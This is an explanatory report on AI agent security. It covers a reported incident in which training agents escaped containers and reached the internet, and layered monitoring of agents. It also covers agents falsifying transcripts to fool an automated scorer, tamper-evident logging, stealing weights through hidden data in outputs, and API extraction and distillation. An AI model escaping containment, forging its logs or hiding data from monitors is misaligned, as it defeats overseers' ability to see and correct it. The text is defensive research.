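The 30 minutes more likely run from the escape late on 9 July than from the agents' first contact with the internet. OpenAI's timeline puts first contact at 00:06 UTC on 8 July and the first leak of data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July, so an alert half an hour after first contact would have given about 76 hours' warning. A warning of just over 30 hours fits better with the escape, when an agent got past the network controls after taking over the machine around its container. In that case, agents would have been online for almost two days before the alert.

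OpenAI ran this replay itself, and nobody has published an independent check. The company also improved its monitors with this incident in mind, so the replay is weak evidence about attacks that look different. Replaying a known attack doesn't measure false alarms either. Alerts help only if responders act on them, and in June responders investigated one and let the run continue.

In the August report, OpenAI also found that its production safety filters would have flagged the ExploitGym outputs as unsafe. But ExploitGym tasks require working attacks, so a filter that flags attacks would also flag an agent that was following the rules. The result for auto-review is more informative. In this Codex mode, a second model examines any tool call that needs extra permissions before the call runs. In preliminary tests, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every July run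 that OpenAI tried.

An incident in September provided better evidence than the replay, because the monitors were running at the time and nobody had tuned them to that event. During training, a model exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and reached the live internet. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for its most advanced models while it strengthened containment. This is one success, and OpenAI is again the only source.

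### How OpenAI's monitors divide the work

Reading every token of every agent's reasoning with a large model would be expensive, so OpenAI's first layer of monitoring uses activation probes, small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in the model's activations. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible and accepts many false alarms. Because the probes may miss unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag to the next layer.

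The value of that sample depends on how long the misbehaviour lasts. If an agent's bad conduct is spread over $m$ pieces of traffic, the probes miss all of them, and each has an independent 5% chance of selection, then the chance that at least one reaches the next layer is

$$1 - 0.95^m$$

If each piece of an attack has a 5% chance of being sampled, the chance of sampling at least one is 51% for an attack with 14 pieces and 95% for one with 60. Random sampling is therefore likely to pick up a campaign that lasts for days but miss one quick theft.

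The next layer is a reviewer model that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, training runs for frontier models and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to this reviewer. The reviewer checks them at the end of each turn and whenever an agent condenses its history. A single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls, so an agent can do a lot between checks. OpenAI is moving towards intervals of no more than 30 minutes.

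If the reviewer flags something suspicious, an investigating agent reads the full history and can run code in an isolated environment to test its findings. One version of this agent looks for security incidents that need a response, and another looks for behaviour that alignment researchers should study. The check against network logs comes last.

All but that last check rely mainly on the model's activations, words and reported actions, so they work only if these reveal what the model is doing. OpenAI calls this property monitorability. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example of a model that states its intention to cheat in its chain of thought, which makes it easier to monitor than one that leaves the intention out. The July agents were easy to monitor in this sense, but later models may not be. OpenAI tests for monitorability during training and before deployment.

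### Transcripts with false entries

Monitoring also depends on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 transcripts from the July runs and found clear signs of falsified tool calls in at least 96, or roughly 7%. In these cases, the agent had arranged for something other than the command shown in the transcript to run, or for a false result to come back. In one test, a command that should have printed one word returned another.

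At least a fifth of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. They believed that ExploitGym's scoring program would check the transcripts for how they had obtained the answer. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's scorer never did this. Wherever the investigators saw agents explain their reasons for tampering, the agents aimed to fool the automated scorer, not human investigators.

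The technique depended on a failure of the execution cut. Some agents broke out of their containers and replaced part of the software that carried out tool calls. The rest of the system then received whatever the replacement reported. But the preparations were visible in the transcripts, which also still contained all the output the agents received. All the falsifications the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot.

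OpenAI is more reassuring, reporting that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with the false results in the transcripts that the investigators received. The two groups may have examined different runs or different logs. Or OpenAI may mean that no agent changed an entry after the system had stored it, in which case a log could still contain results that were already false when they arrived. Wijk and colleagues, who didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, also found no case where an agent successfully changed a stored entry.

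The investigators are open about the limits of their count:

- They may have missed subtle falsification, because a good fake is hard to notice.
- OpenAI selected and supplied the data. It attested that the transcripts were unredacted, but the investigators couldn't query its systems themselves or use the main model involved.
- Most transcripts lacked a little activity, partly because containers had been reset, and individual actions had no timestamps. By tracing a random sample of 100 messages to their authors, the investigators estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.
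- They had six days and an enormous amount of text, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of about $400,000 in credits. Agents running on the same model made up about 5% of those in the attack. The investigators caught it making errors and couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

The 7% is therefore a minimum for these transcripts. It doesn't estimate how often ordinary agents falsify records, because these agents were unusual. Many had impossible tasks and shared tampering tools with one another.

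### Why the agent must not be able to write to the log

A log is useful as evidence only if misbehaviour would make it look different. Let $M$ mean that the agent misbehaved and $C$ that its log looks clean. Bayes' rule gives the odds of misbehaviour after someone has read a clean log:

$$\frac{P(M \mid C)}{P(\text{not } M \mid C)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(\text{not } M)} \times \frac{P(C \mid M)}{P(C \mid \text{not } M)}$$

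Suppose well-behaved agents always leave clean logs, and the log reveals misbehaviour 95% of the time. The probability of a clean log given misbehaviour, $P(C \mid M)$, is then 0.05, so a clean log reduces the odds of misbehaviour by a factor of 20. If the agent can edit the log and wants to hide what it did, $P(C \mid M)$ rises to about 1, and a clean log is almost no evidence of good behaviour.

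Some of the July agents found log files inside their containers and realised that they could edit or delete them. They correctly concluded that these files weren't the authoritative copy, but a few edited them anyway in case it helped. The authoritative copy was elsewhere, so their edits didn't remove it.

Log entries also have to leave the agent's machine promptly, because any still in the container are lost if it fails. This is one reason the transcripts had gaps. The separate session log in Anthropic's Managed Agents addresses both problems.

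A log can also be built so that later changes are detectable. Each entry $e_i$ gets a fingerprint that depends on the previous one:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

Here $H$ is a cryptographic hash, a function for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same result. If someone alters an old entry, its fingerprint and all the later ones stop matching. However, someone who controls the whole log can recalculate the fingerprints, so a copy of the latest one has to be on a system they don't control. The July agents needed a similar safeguard after problems with impersonation on their message board, and they worked out a way to sign messages cryptographically.

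Fingerprints protect an entry only after it has been stored. They can't show that the entry was true or that the system recorded every event, so some records have to come from a point the agent doesn't control. If an agent takes over its container and makes an upload look like a harmless test, a separate network device will still record the data going out.

The monitoring system's own credentials need the same protection. On 19 July, agents that had taken over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. These credentials were stored with the secrets of the systems being monitored, so one intrusion exposed both. Many sandboxes also used the same login for the package service, so a log entry under that login couldn't by itself show which agent had acted.

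### Checks inside the harness and checks outside it

Moving monitors away from the agent protects them, but it can leave them with too little information. *SafeHarness*, a paper that proposes building security into the harness, argues that checks detached from the harness lack the context they need. For example, an agent deleting a folder is fine if the developer asked for a clean-up, but a serious problem if the instruction came from a web page. A sensor in the sandbox records the same deletion in both cases. The harness has the developer's request and the text of the web page, and it can refuse the command before it runs.

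An integrated check fails when the harness fails. OpenAI drew the opposite lesson from July and recommends several independent controls, including some that protect the monitoring and security systems from attack.

Context can be copied, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. OpenAI's reviewer is a separate model that receives the same context the agent had when it acted. A monitor can therefore run on another machine, under another team's control, and still receive the developer's request and the web page. It will usually be slower than a check in the harness, and it can stop a command only if the harness or sandbox waits for its result.

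Giving a monitor more context also has risks. If the monitor is a language model, text that misled the agent may mislead the monitor too. Wijk and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts it was reading, and they worry that this made its summaries too charitable. Some rules are better enforced without any context. A firewall blocks a forbidden address whatever reasons the agent gives, so a misleading explanation can't get the request through.

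A sensible arrangement is to have the harness check individual tool calls, since it has the context and can block them. A copy of everything then goes to a monitor and a log that the harness can't change. Separate equipment keeps network records, which provide a check on both the harness and the monitor's log. The July attack supports keeping the monitor, log and network records separate from the harness, because the agents took over the software that reported on their actions.

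### Privacy

All of this monitoring requires someone to read, or at least store, what agents are working on. An agent's transcript may contain unreleased code, medical records, private messages and any password that a command printed. A monitoring archive collects this material in one place, which makes it an attractive target for attackers.

Some customers insist on zero data retention. The provider can still check requests automatically during processing and block them, but it can't go back a week later to read what an account was doing. GTG-1002 shows why that matters, since each task looked harmless and the evidence was in the sustained pattern. A provider could keep a limited record without the text, such as a warning score, an account number and a time. That would preserve some ability to notice patterns, but an investigator couldn't read the requests to judge whether a warning was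 justified.

Encrypted inference uses special hardware that can keep inputs and outputs unreadable even to the people who run the server. Monitoring software would then have to work inside the protected area, and its designers would have to decide in advance what it may reveal to a human. If it may reveal nothing, it can block suspicious requests, but nobody can investigate them. If it may release whole conversations that it flags as suspicious, customers have to trust it to flag the right ones.

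Customers who run the harness themselves, as Managed Agents now allows, also keep the best record of what it did. This works well when the agent might harm the customer, who has both the records and a reason to check them, but badly when the customer is the threat. The spies behind GTG-1002 had complete harness logs but would not have shared them, so only monitoring by the provider or the victims could have caught them.

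Companies' need to protect their own secrets also limits what outsiders can learn after an incident. Wijk and colleagues included more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning in their private report to OpenAI. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, let them publish only 30, and they had to paraphrase others. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers can't check this because the full transcripts remain with OpenAI.

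## Whether an agent can reach the model weights

A model's owner can monitor requests and refuse inference only while the model runs on the owner's servers. Once a criminal, a spy, an employee or the agent itself has copied the weights to another machine, the owner can neither switch that copy off nor see what it does. Security engineers call such unauthorised copying exfiltration.

### The outside-attacker argument

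In Redwood Research's laptop example, the agent was no better placed to steal its own weights than any outside hacker. That argument has four premises:

1. The machine where the agent's code runs holds no copy of the weights.
2. That machine has no privileged network path to the inference server. It uses the public API, as any customer's machine does.
3. It holds no credential that opens the provider's internal systems.
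4. The API returns only the model's output.

How far the first three hold depends on the arrangement.

| Arrangement | No weights on the machine | No privileged path | No useful credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent on a customer's laptop | Holds | Holds | Holds; the model key only buys output |
| Sandbox run by the customer, harness anywhere | Holds | Holds if the provider treats the sandbox's connection as untrusted | Holds; any connection key has narrow permissions |
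| Sandbox run by the model's provider | Holds if the provider keeps weights off sandbox machines | Depends on the provider's internal network | Depends on what the provider leaves in the sandbox |
| Everything on one machine | Fails | Fails | Irrelevant, since code may be able to read the file directly |

The fourth premise depends on the server's software. It failed for SGLang, where a flaw let strangers copy the weights from an exposed server. The first three can also fail if the customer is an engineer at the company that trained the model, because the engineer's laptop may hold logins for internal systems. An agent that uses those logins has insider access.

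An agent differs from an ordinary hacker in that its output originates on the inference server, but this probably helps it very little. A model computes with its weights but doesn't receive them as text it could repeat, and the server passes the output on without running it as a command.

Even when all four premises hold, the conclusion only compares an agent with an outside attacker. Outsiders can still break in, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. A provider whose agents run on customers' machines may not need a separate defence against those agents, but its defence against outsiders must be able to stop attackers as skilled as its own best model.

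### Using a model and holding its file

When someone uses a model through an inference server, the model's owner can filter their requests, limit the number of requests and end their access. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model without these controls. They can also train it further, which Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) treats as a likely way to remove a model's safeguards.

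*Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used Claude Mythos Preview through access that Anthropic had given to a contractor. It happened on the day Anthropic launched a limited release of the model. The breach was serious, but Anthropic could end the group's use of the model by withdrawing the contractor's access. Withdrawing access would not stop a group that had stolen the weights from running the model itself.

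The same difference affects how a company should let research agents run experiments on models. Redwood Research recommends that the agents call a shared inference service where possible. The company can put any monitoring it likes on that service, whereas an agent that has the weights on its own machine can run them in any way.

A thief also needs somewhere to put the weights and hardware to run them. Shlegeris thought in 2024 that an agent might struggle to find a server to receive them. Finding one looks easier now that OpenAI's agents have taken over a customer's container at Modal and servers at Hugging Face. Hardware is a bigger problem, since a model the size of Kimi K3 needs at least eight large accelerators.

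### Locks on the file

The simplest protection is to let very few people and programs read the weights. Anthropic tightened this access in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections for models that might help people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction. An employee who needs the weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, so a thief who takes over one employee's account would still need that approval. The permission expires automatically. Staff computers also block programs that aren't on an approved list. Anthropic says its ASL-3 security programme has more than 100 controls, including these.

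The next protection is to stop the inference server from opening connections. The server has to answer requests, but Redwood Research sees no reason to let it contact other machines. A firewall can then block a direct upload even if an attacker controls the server. The attacker could still try to send the weights to the harness's machine, disguised as a reply, and upload them from there. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) recommends letting a message leave only if it matches an incoming request. The attacker would then need an outside accomplice to send requests, and a provider that checks its customers' identities might be able to trace that person.

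How strong these protections need to be depends on the thief. The research organisation RAND proposed five security levels in 2024, which Rinberg and colleagues summarise as follows:

| Level | Attacks the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates or insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
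| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the very best of those institutions |

The description of SL5 is more cautious than the others. It requires only that someone could plausibly claim the system would stop such attacks.

ASL-3 is closest to SL3, though Anthropic doesn't define it by RAND's scale. It covers theft by criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary employees. It excludes state programmes that target Anthropic specifically and "sophisticated insiders", Anthropic's term for people who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. The standard therefore doesn't cover the employees with the best opportunity to steal the weights, although two-party approval should still make theft harder for them.

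### How long the weights take to leave

Large size is an advantage for the defender. If a model has $N$ weights of $p$ bytes each and the thief can send $r$ bits per second, copying it takes

$$t = \frac{8Np}{r}$$

A model with a trillion weights at one byte each is $8 \times 10^{12}$ bits. The table gives the time to move it by several routes.

| Route | Total rate | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One connection at 100 Mbit/s | 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours |
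| One connection at 1 Mbit/s | 1 Mbit/s | 93 days |
| 10,000 servers at 1 Mbit/s each | 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes |
| One stream of output text | 1,700 bit/s | 149 years |
| 10,000 streams of output text | 17 Mbit/s | 5.4 days |

The text figures are based on 100 tokens per second and 17 bits per token. A choice among 131,072 tokens, a realistic vocabulary size, carries $\log_2 131{,}072 = 17$ bits.

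A limit on each server or user is therefore not enough. At one megabit per second, stealing the weights over a single connection would take three months, which gives the owner time to notice. But a thief who controls 10,000 servers with that limit can take a different piece of the file from each and finish in about 13 minutes, before anyone has read the first alert. The owner needs a limit on the combined traffic leaving all the machines that hold the weights, enforced by equipment that those machines can't reconfigure.

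These times could be too long or too short. The file may be bigger or smaller than a terabyte. Kimi K3's 1.6 terabytes would take about a day and a half to send at 100 Mbit/s, but a thief willing to accept a less accurate model could compress the weights first. Other traffic on the connection would slow the transfer, but a data centre usually has more than one connection.

The estimated times for text are probably much too short, because 17 bits per token is an upper bound. To reach it, the thief would have to choose every token freely, and the output would be gibberish that a simple filter could catch. Readable text carries far less hidden data. However, a large provider may serve more than 10,000 streams at once, and replies may contain more than text, both of which would shorten the times. Rinberg and colleagues recommend withholding the model's internal scores and sending replies at a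 steady pace, because a thief could hide data in the scores or the timing.

The calculation does not apply to some thefts. Someone could carry storage devices out of the building. A thief who already has an encrypted backup needs only the key, which may be 32 bytes long. A competitor might also imitate the model by training on its answers, without access to the file.

As part of ASL-3, Anthropic introduced egress bandwidth controls, which limit how fast data can leave the environments that hold model weights. Security systems can block unusually heavy traffic. In 2025 Anthropic called the controls preliminary and did not say what the limit was. It expected eventually to set the limit low enough that a thief would have great difficulty stealing the weights before being detected, even after compromising much else. Introducing the controls had already forced the company to find out which data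 was leaving its systems and why.

Separating the harness from the inference server makes a low limit more practical. Agents download packages, copy code repositories and upload files. If they did this on the machines that hold the weights, the limit would have to allow for all that traffic. An inference server on its own mostly sends replies, which are small.

But the replies of a whole service add up to a lot of data. In an example from Rinberg and colleagues, a provider sends out a terabyte of text a day, an average of about 93 Mbit/s. The provider can't limit total outgoing traffic to less than that without cutting off customers. A thief who could fill all of that traffic with weights would have a one-terabyte model in about a day, and the volume of traffic would look normal.

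### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A thief can hide data in this flow through the choice of words, a technique called steganography, so a filter that looks for strange text will find nothing. For example, where the model could equally well write "fix" or "repair", a thief who controls the inference server can make it write "fix" for 0 and "repair" for 1. An accomplice sends ordinary requests as a customer and reads the bits from the answers.

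Rinberg and colleagues propose to catch this by recalculating the answers. When a server picks a token at random, the randomness comes from a number called a seed. With one common method, the server picks

$$Y^* = \arg\max_i \left(\frac{\ell_i}{T} + g_i\right)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's score for token $i$, $T$ is the temperature, and $g_i$ is a random-looking number calculated from the seed. Anyone who has the model, the prompt and the seed can therefore work out which token the server should have sent, and can detect a problem if, for example, the customer received "repair" instead of "fix".

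Rounding sometimes causes innocent mismatches. Processors round numbers as they add them, and the order of addition may depend on how many requests share a batch. A different order changes the scores slightly, which can change the chosen token when two are almost tied. A thief can hide only among mismatches like these, so the verification server estimates how likely rounding is to have caused each one.

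In the proposed system, the API server logs every prompt, answer and seed. A separate verification server runs a random selection of the logged prompts and answers through a trusted copy of the model. Because each answer already exists, the server can check all its tokens in one pass, which is several times more efficient than generating them. Cryptographic proofs of correct computation would give stronger assurance, but they take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models the size of Llama 2, according to Rinberg and colleagues.

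The random selection can be small. If 1% of messages contain hidden data, a verifier that checks about 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one. But the verifier may need many such messages before the evidence is clear, and it has to check about 12,500 to be 99% sure of including 100.

The researchers tested the method on four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. They classed a token as safe if rounding could plausibly explain it. Other tokens were suspicious if they were among the model's top few choices and dangerous otherwise. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they calculate that a thief could send less than 0.5% of the data that unrestricted tokens could carry, which would slow the theft more than 200-fold. The theft that takes 5.4 days in the table would take about three years.

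That result depends on several assumptions:

- Data can leave only through the answers, so the thief has no side channel such as timing.
- The verification server is honest and cannot itself leak the weights.
- The logs are complete, and nobody can alter them unnoticed.
- The thief can't predict which messages the verifier will check.
- Every answer belongs to a request.
- The thief can't choose or influence the seed.

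The paper assumes that the thief completely controls the inference server, so the logging, the seeds and the verifier have to be on other systems that the thief hasn't reached. In the paper's main text, outside customers can also choose their own seeds, which conflicts with the assumption that the seeds are out of the thief's reach. A provider that wants the stronger protection shouldn't offer that option.

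The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below $10^{-2}$, or 1%, but its introduction gives $10^{-2}$%, which is a hundred times lower. On a million honest tokens, the first rate would mean up to 10,000 false alarms and the second would mean 100.

The other problem is that the 0.5% comes from measurements on honest text, where suspicious tokens are rare. With the cut-off at the model's top eight choices, a thief could pick any of the eight at every position, sending $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits per token without producing a dangerous one. The bound therefore protects the weights only if somebody also reacts when suspicious tokens become common. The researchers left whoever runs the system to decide how to combine evidence from many tokens.

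### Pooling weak evidence

That choice mattered a great deal. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested the simplest version, which raises an alarm at the first dangerous token. Warr, who works at Anthropic, is also an author of the 2025 paper. The researchers first simulated a thief who doesn't know the seed and hides data wherever the model's top choices are nearly tied. The rule caught none of these thefts, because all the altered tokens were suspicious rather than dangerous. It also raised an alarm on every honest stream of 250 responses in that test.

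The false alarms come from checking so many times. If each honest response had a 1% chance of triggering an alarm, 250 responses would have a 92% chance of triggering at least one.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead keep a running score that starts at 1. After each response, they multiply it by

$$E = 1 + \lambda(A - q)$$

$A$ is 1 if the response contains a mismatch that rounding would rarely cause, and 0 otherwise. The value $q$ is a cautious estimate of how often honest responses contain such a mismatch, and $\lambda$ is a weight chosen before the response arrives. With $q = 0.1$ and the largest permitted weight, $\lambda = 5$, a response with a mismatch of this kind multiplies the score by 5.5, and a response without one halves it. On honest traffic the average factor is at most 1, so the score tends not to grow. The alarm sounds when the score reaches 200. The chance that an honest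 service ever triggers it is at most 0.5%, however long the monitoring continues. Allowing for errors in estimating $q$ raises that limit to 1%. The actual system averages seven scores, each for a different degree of surprise.

The new method caught every simulated theft in which the thief didn't know the seed, and it raised no false alarms. A thief who knows the seed is harder to catch, because they can limit their changes to tokens where rounding errors are most plausible.

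| Model | Thief without the seed: median responses before alarm | Thief with the seed: highest rate tested, bits per token | Thief with the seed: share caught within 250 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0.036 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 0.047 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0.030 | 0% |

The two models where the thief usually escaped, OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, use only part of their weights for each token. They also produced three to four times as many innocent mismatches per token as the other two models, which made the theft harder to detect. The researchers tested only four models, so they don't conclude that this design is the cause. But large commercial models often use the same design, so a provider would have to measure its own error rate before relying on the method, and again whenever its software or its customers' prompts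 changed.

The rates that escaped detection are so low that moving the trillion-weight model through 10,000 streams at 0.030 bits per token would take about eight years, by which time the model would be worth little. A thief who goes undetected over 250 responses might also be caught by longer monitoring. But a 256-bit encryption key would need only about 8,400 tokens, which one stream produces in less than a minute and a half. Verification can therefore protect the weights themselves but not the key to a stolen backup, so the provider has to keep such keys off its inference servers.

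### Encrypting weights while they are in use

Encryption can protect the weights on a disk or a network, but a processor has to decrypt them to compute with them. Whoever controls the machine's operating system can then usually read them from memory. Confidential computing prevents this by running the program in protected memory, such as the enclave in the AEGIS router.

*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to models that run on the user's own device, where the outside-attacker argument fails. The design puts the agent's harness, the inference engine and each outside application in separate protected virtual machines. As in AEGIS, the hardware signs a statement identifying the software it is running, and the model's owner sends the weights only after checking that statement. The harness can exchange messages with the inference engine but can't read its memory, so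 there is an inference cut even though both run on the same device.

The protection slowed the agents by less than 5.15% compared with ordinary separate processes. No commercial device yet supports the Arm technology the design uses, so the researchers measured this on a prototype built from a small, cheap computer. The result is weak evidence of the slowdown for a trillion-weight model spread over many accelerators.

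Abdollahi and colleagues exclude physical attacks and side channels in the processor. This is a large exclusion for a device in a user's hands, because the user has unlimited time alone with the hardware and physical attacks have already extracted secrets from enclaves. Such attacks are harder in a guarded data centre, where confidential computing is more useful against an intruder or administrator who controls the operating system but has no physical access to the machine.

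The signed statement identifies the protected inference engine but doesn't show that the engine is free of flaws. If the engine had a weakness like SGLang's, a request could still extract the weights through the API.

### Anthropic's work since 2025

Anthropic's ASL-3 report suggested that the company might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connections. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records how that idea developed. In February 2026 the company proposed a small mock research environment with isolated networks and a few limited remote connections, to find out how much such security would slow its staff. The security was aimed at the world's best-resourced attackers, much like those of RAND's SL5. The company also considered studying whether confidential computing could cover all its model research and development, but did not include this among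 the two projects it listed in April. By May, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years.

Anthropic has since become more optimistic about isolating inference. In an October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had built prototype environments and planned to deploy inference systems in isolated environments soon. Inference is a sensible place to start because it needs far fewer connections than research does. The prototypes mainly tested the effect on productivity, and Anthropic gave physical security less attention.

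Anthropic has also built a prototype that runs on its production inference systems and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. To do this, it began signing all its internal token traffic, which exposed one rare and harmless error. Anthropic said the prototype was meant to detect a model that attackers had altered, whereas Rinberg and colleagues were looking for stolen weights. The same kind of check could serve both purposes, but Anthropic has not reported how much hidden data its prototype would let through.

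The same update added goals for the physical security of data centres and the security of the computing platform. Anthropic considers both more important now that it is building its own data centres. These goals are part of a wider list of security improvements, most of which the company aims to complete by July 2027.

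## Copying a model through its API

Limits on outgoing traffic, encrypted memory and recalculated answers protect the file that holds the weights. But the model's owner still has to send answers to paying customers, and someone who collects enough of them can copy part of what the model does without breaking into anything.

An attacker with only an API key might work out a small part of the model's weights exactly, or train another model to imitate its answers, which is called distillation. The attacker might also get the model to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions that a harness or server places ahead of the user's request.

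System prompts are usually the easiest of these to get and the least valuable. A model can repeat its system prompt, unlike its weights, because the prompt is part of its input. If the harness runs on the customer's computer, the customer may be able to read its instructions and tool definitions without querying the model. A competitor could use them to learn how a product works, and an attacker could learn which rules to get around. But they contain none of the model's ability, and the developer can rewrite them quickly. A system prompt should never contain a password, since anyone who extracts the prompt also gets the password.

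### Working out the last layer

Until early 2024, a few dollars' worth of requests could reveal part of the weights of some commercial models. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this on OpenAI models, with the company's permission.

The method depends on how a language model produces its output. The model first condenses the text so far into a hidden state, a list of $h$ numbers. Its last layer then turns the hidden state $g$ into one score for every token in the vocabulary, by multiplying it by a grid of weights $W$:

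$$z = Wg$$

The grid has a row for each token and a column for each number in the hidden state. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state. LLaMA 65B, an open model, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden state of 8,192 numbers, so its 32,000 scores cannot all vary independently.

A toy model with $h = 2$ and four tokens has the same property. Let its last layer be

$$\begin{pmatrix} z_{\text{fix}} \\ z_{\text{repair}} \\ z_{\text{test}} \\ z_{\text{stop}} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} g_1 \\ g_2 \end{pmatrix}$$

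Three prompts might then give these scores:

| Prompt | Hidden state (secret) | fix | repair | test | stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| B | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| C | (−1, 3) | −1 | 3 | 2 | −5 |

An attacker who sees only the scores can notice that row C is twice row A minus row B. The scores for every later prompt are also some combination of rows A and B, so the attacker concludes that $h = 2$. All of this model's scores lie on one plane in the four-dimensional space of possible scores.

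Knowing the plane is almost the same as knowing $W$. The attacker lacks only the coordinates that the model uses on it, because for any invertible $h \times h$ grid $G$,

$$Wg = (WG)(G^{-1}g)$$

The outputs are identical whether the last layer is $W$ or $WG$, so no number of prompts can distinguish them.

A real model rounds its numbers, so a new set of scores never fits the earlier ones perfectly. Carlini and colleagues therefore looked for the point where the mismatch suddenly became tiny. On the open model Pythia 1.4B, whose hidden state has 2,048 numbers, they found it at 2,047.

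Commercial APIs didn't return the full list of scores. OpenAI's API returned probabilities for the five most likely tokens, and a setting called logit bias let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. By combining these features, the researchers could reconstruct the rest of the list.

| OpenAI model | Size of hidden state | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the whole last layer |
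|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct. The researchers extracted the whole layer only from ada and babbage, and deleted the data afterwards. They withheld the GPT-3.5 sizes at OpenAI's request. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently used the same weakness to estimate the size for gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, for under $1,000.

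Stealing the last layer gives an attacker only a small part of the model. In LLaMA 65B, this layer has about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total, and it can't produce text without the layers that compute the hidden state. The size of the hidden state does give competitors a clue to the size of the whole model. Carlini and colleagues expected no immediate practical consequences from stealing this layer, and they saw no obvious way to extract the earlier layers, which are not simple multiplications.

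OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the researchers warned them, either blocking the attack or making it more expensive. One remedy is to let customers use logit bias or see probabilities, but never both in the same request. With logit bias alone, the attack is still possible but costs about ten times as much. Removing logit bias would prevent it, but developers use that setting to keep a model's output within a required format or to adjust its style without retraining. Replacing logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens would preserve some of these uses.

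Hiding the probabilities also makes it harder for honest customers to verify which model they are using. Finlayson and colleagues showed that full outputs can identify which model produced them and reveal some kinds of update. A customer who suspects a relay of substituting a cheaper model could use these outputs to test for it.

### Training on the answers

Distillation needs no probabilities, only text. The imitator sends prompts to the stronger model, called the teacher, and stores each prompt $x_i$ with its answer $y_i$. It then trains its own model, the student, by adjusting the student's weights $\theta$ to reduce

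$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \sum_t \log p_\theta\left(y_{i,t} \mid x_i,\ y_{i,<t}\right)$$

$y_{i,t}$ is the token at position $t$ in an answer, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the student assigns to that token after reading the prompt and the earlier part of the answer. $L$ falls as the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote. This is ordinary supervised training, with the teacher's answers in place of human-written ones.

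An imitator that runs its own harness can record entire agent sessions, including each command, its result and the model's next step. It can then train a student model on these sessions to work through long tasks. The imitator can also use the original model to grade the student's attempts for reinforcement learning, or to write new training tasks.

This procedure does not recover the teacher's weights. The student may have a different size and design, and it may match the teacher on the collected prompts but differ greatly on others. The imitator also needs a capable base model, hardware to train it and staff with the expertise to do so. Someone who steals the weights gets all the model's abilities, including any that the collected prompts would have missed.

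AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but their terms of service forbid competitors from distilling those models without permission.

### The campaigns that developers disclosed in 2026

In 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic published its first detailed counts in February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), and larger ones in September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). All the figures below are Anthropic's. An exchange is one request and its answer.

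| Accused company | Disclosed | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Not given | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for the three February campaigns | Reasoning, marking answers |
| Moonshot AI | February | Not given | Over 3.4 million | As above | Agent skills, coding, data analysis |
| MiniMax | February | Not given | Over 13 million | As above | Agentic coding, tool use |
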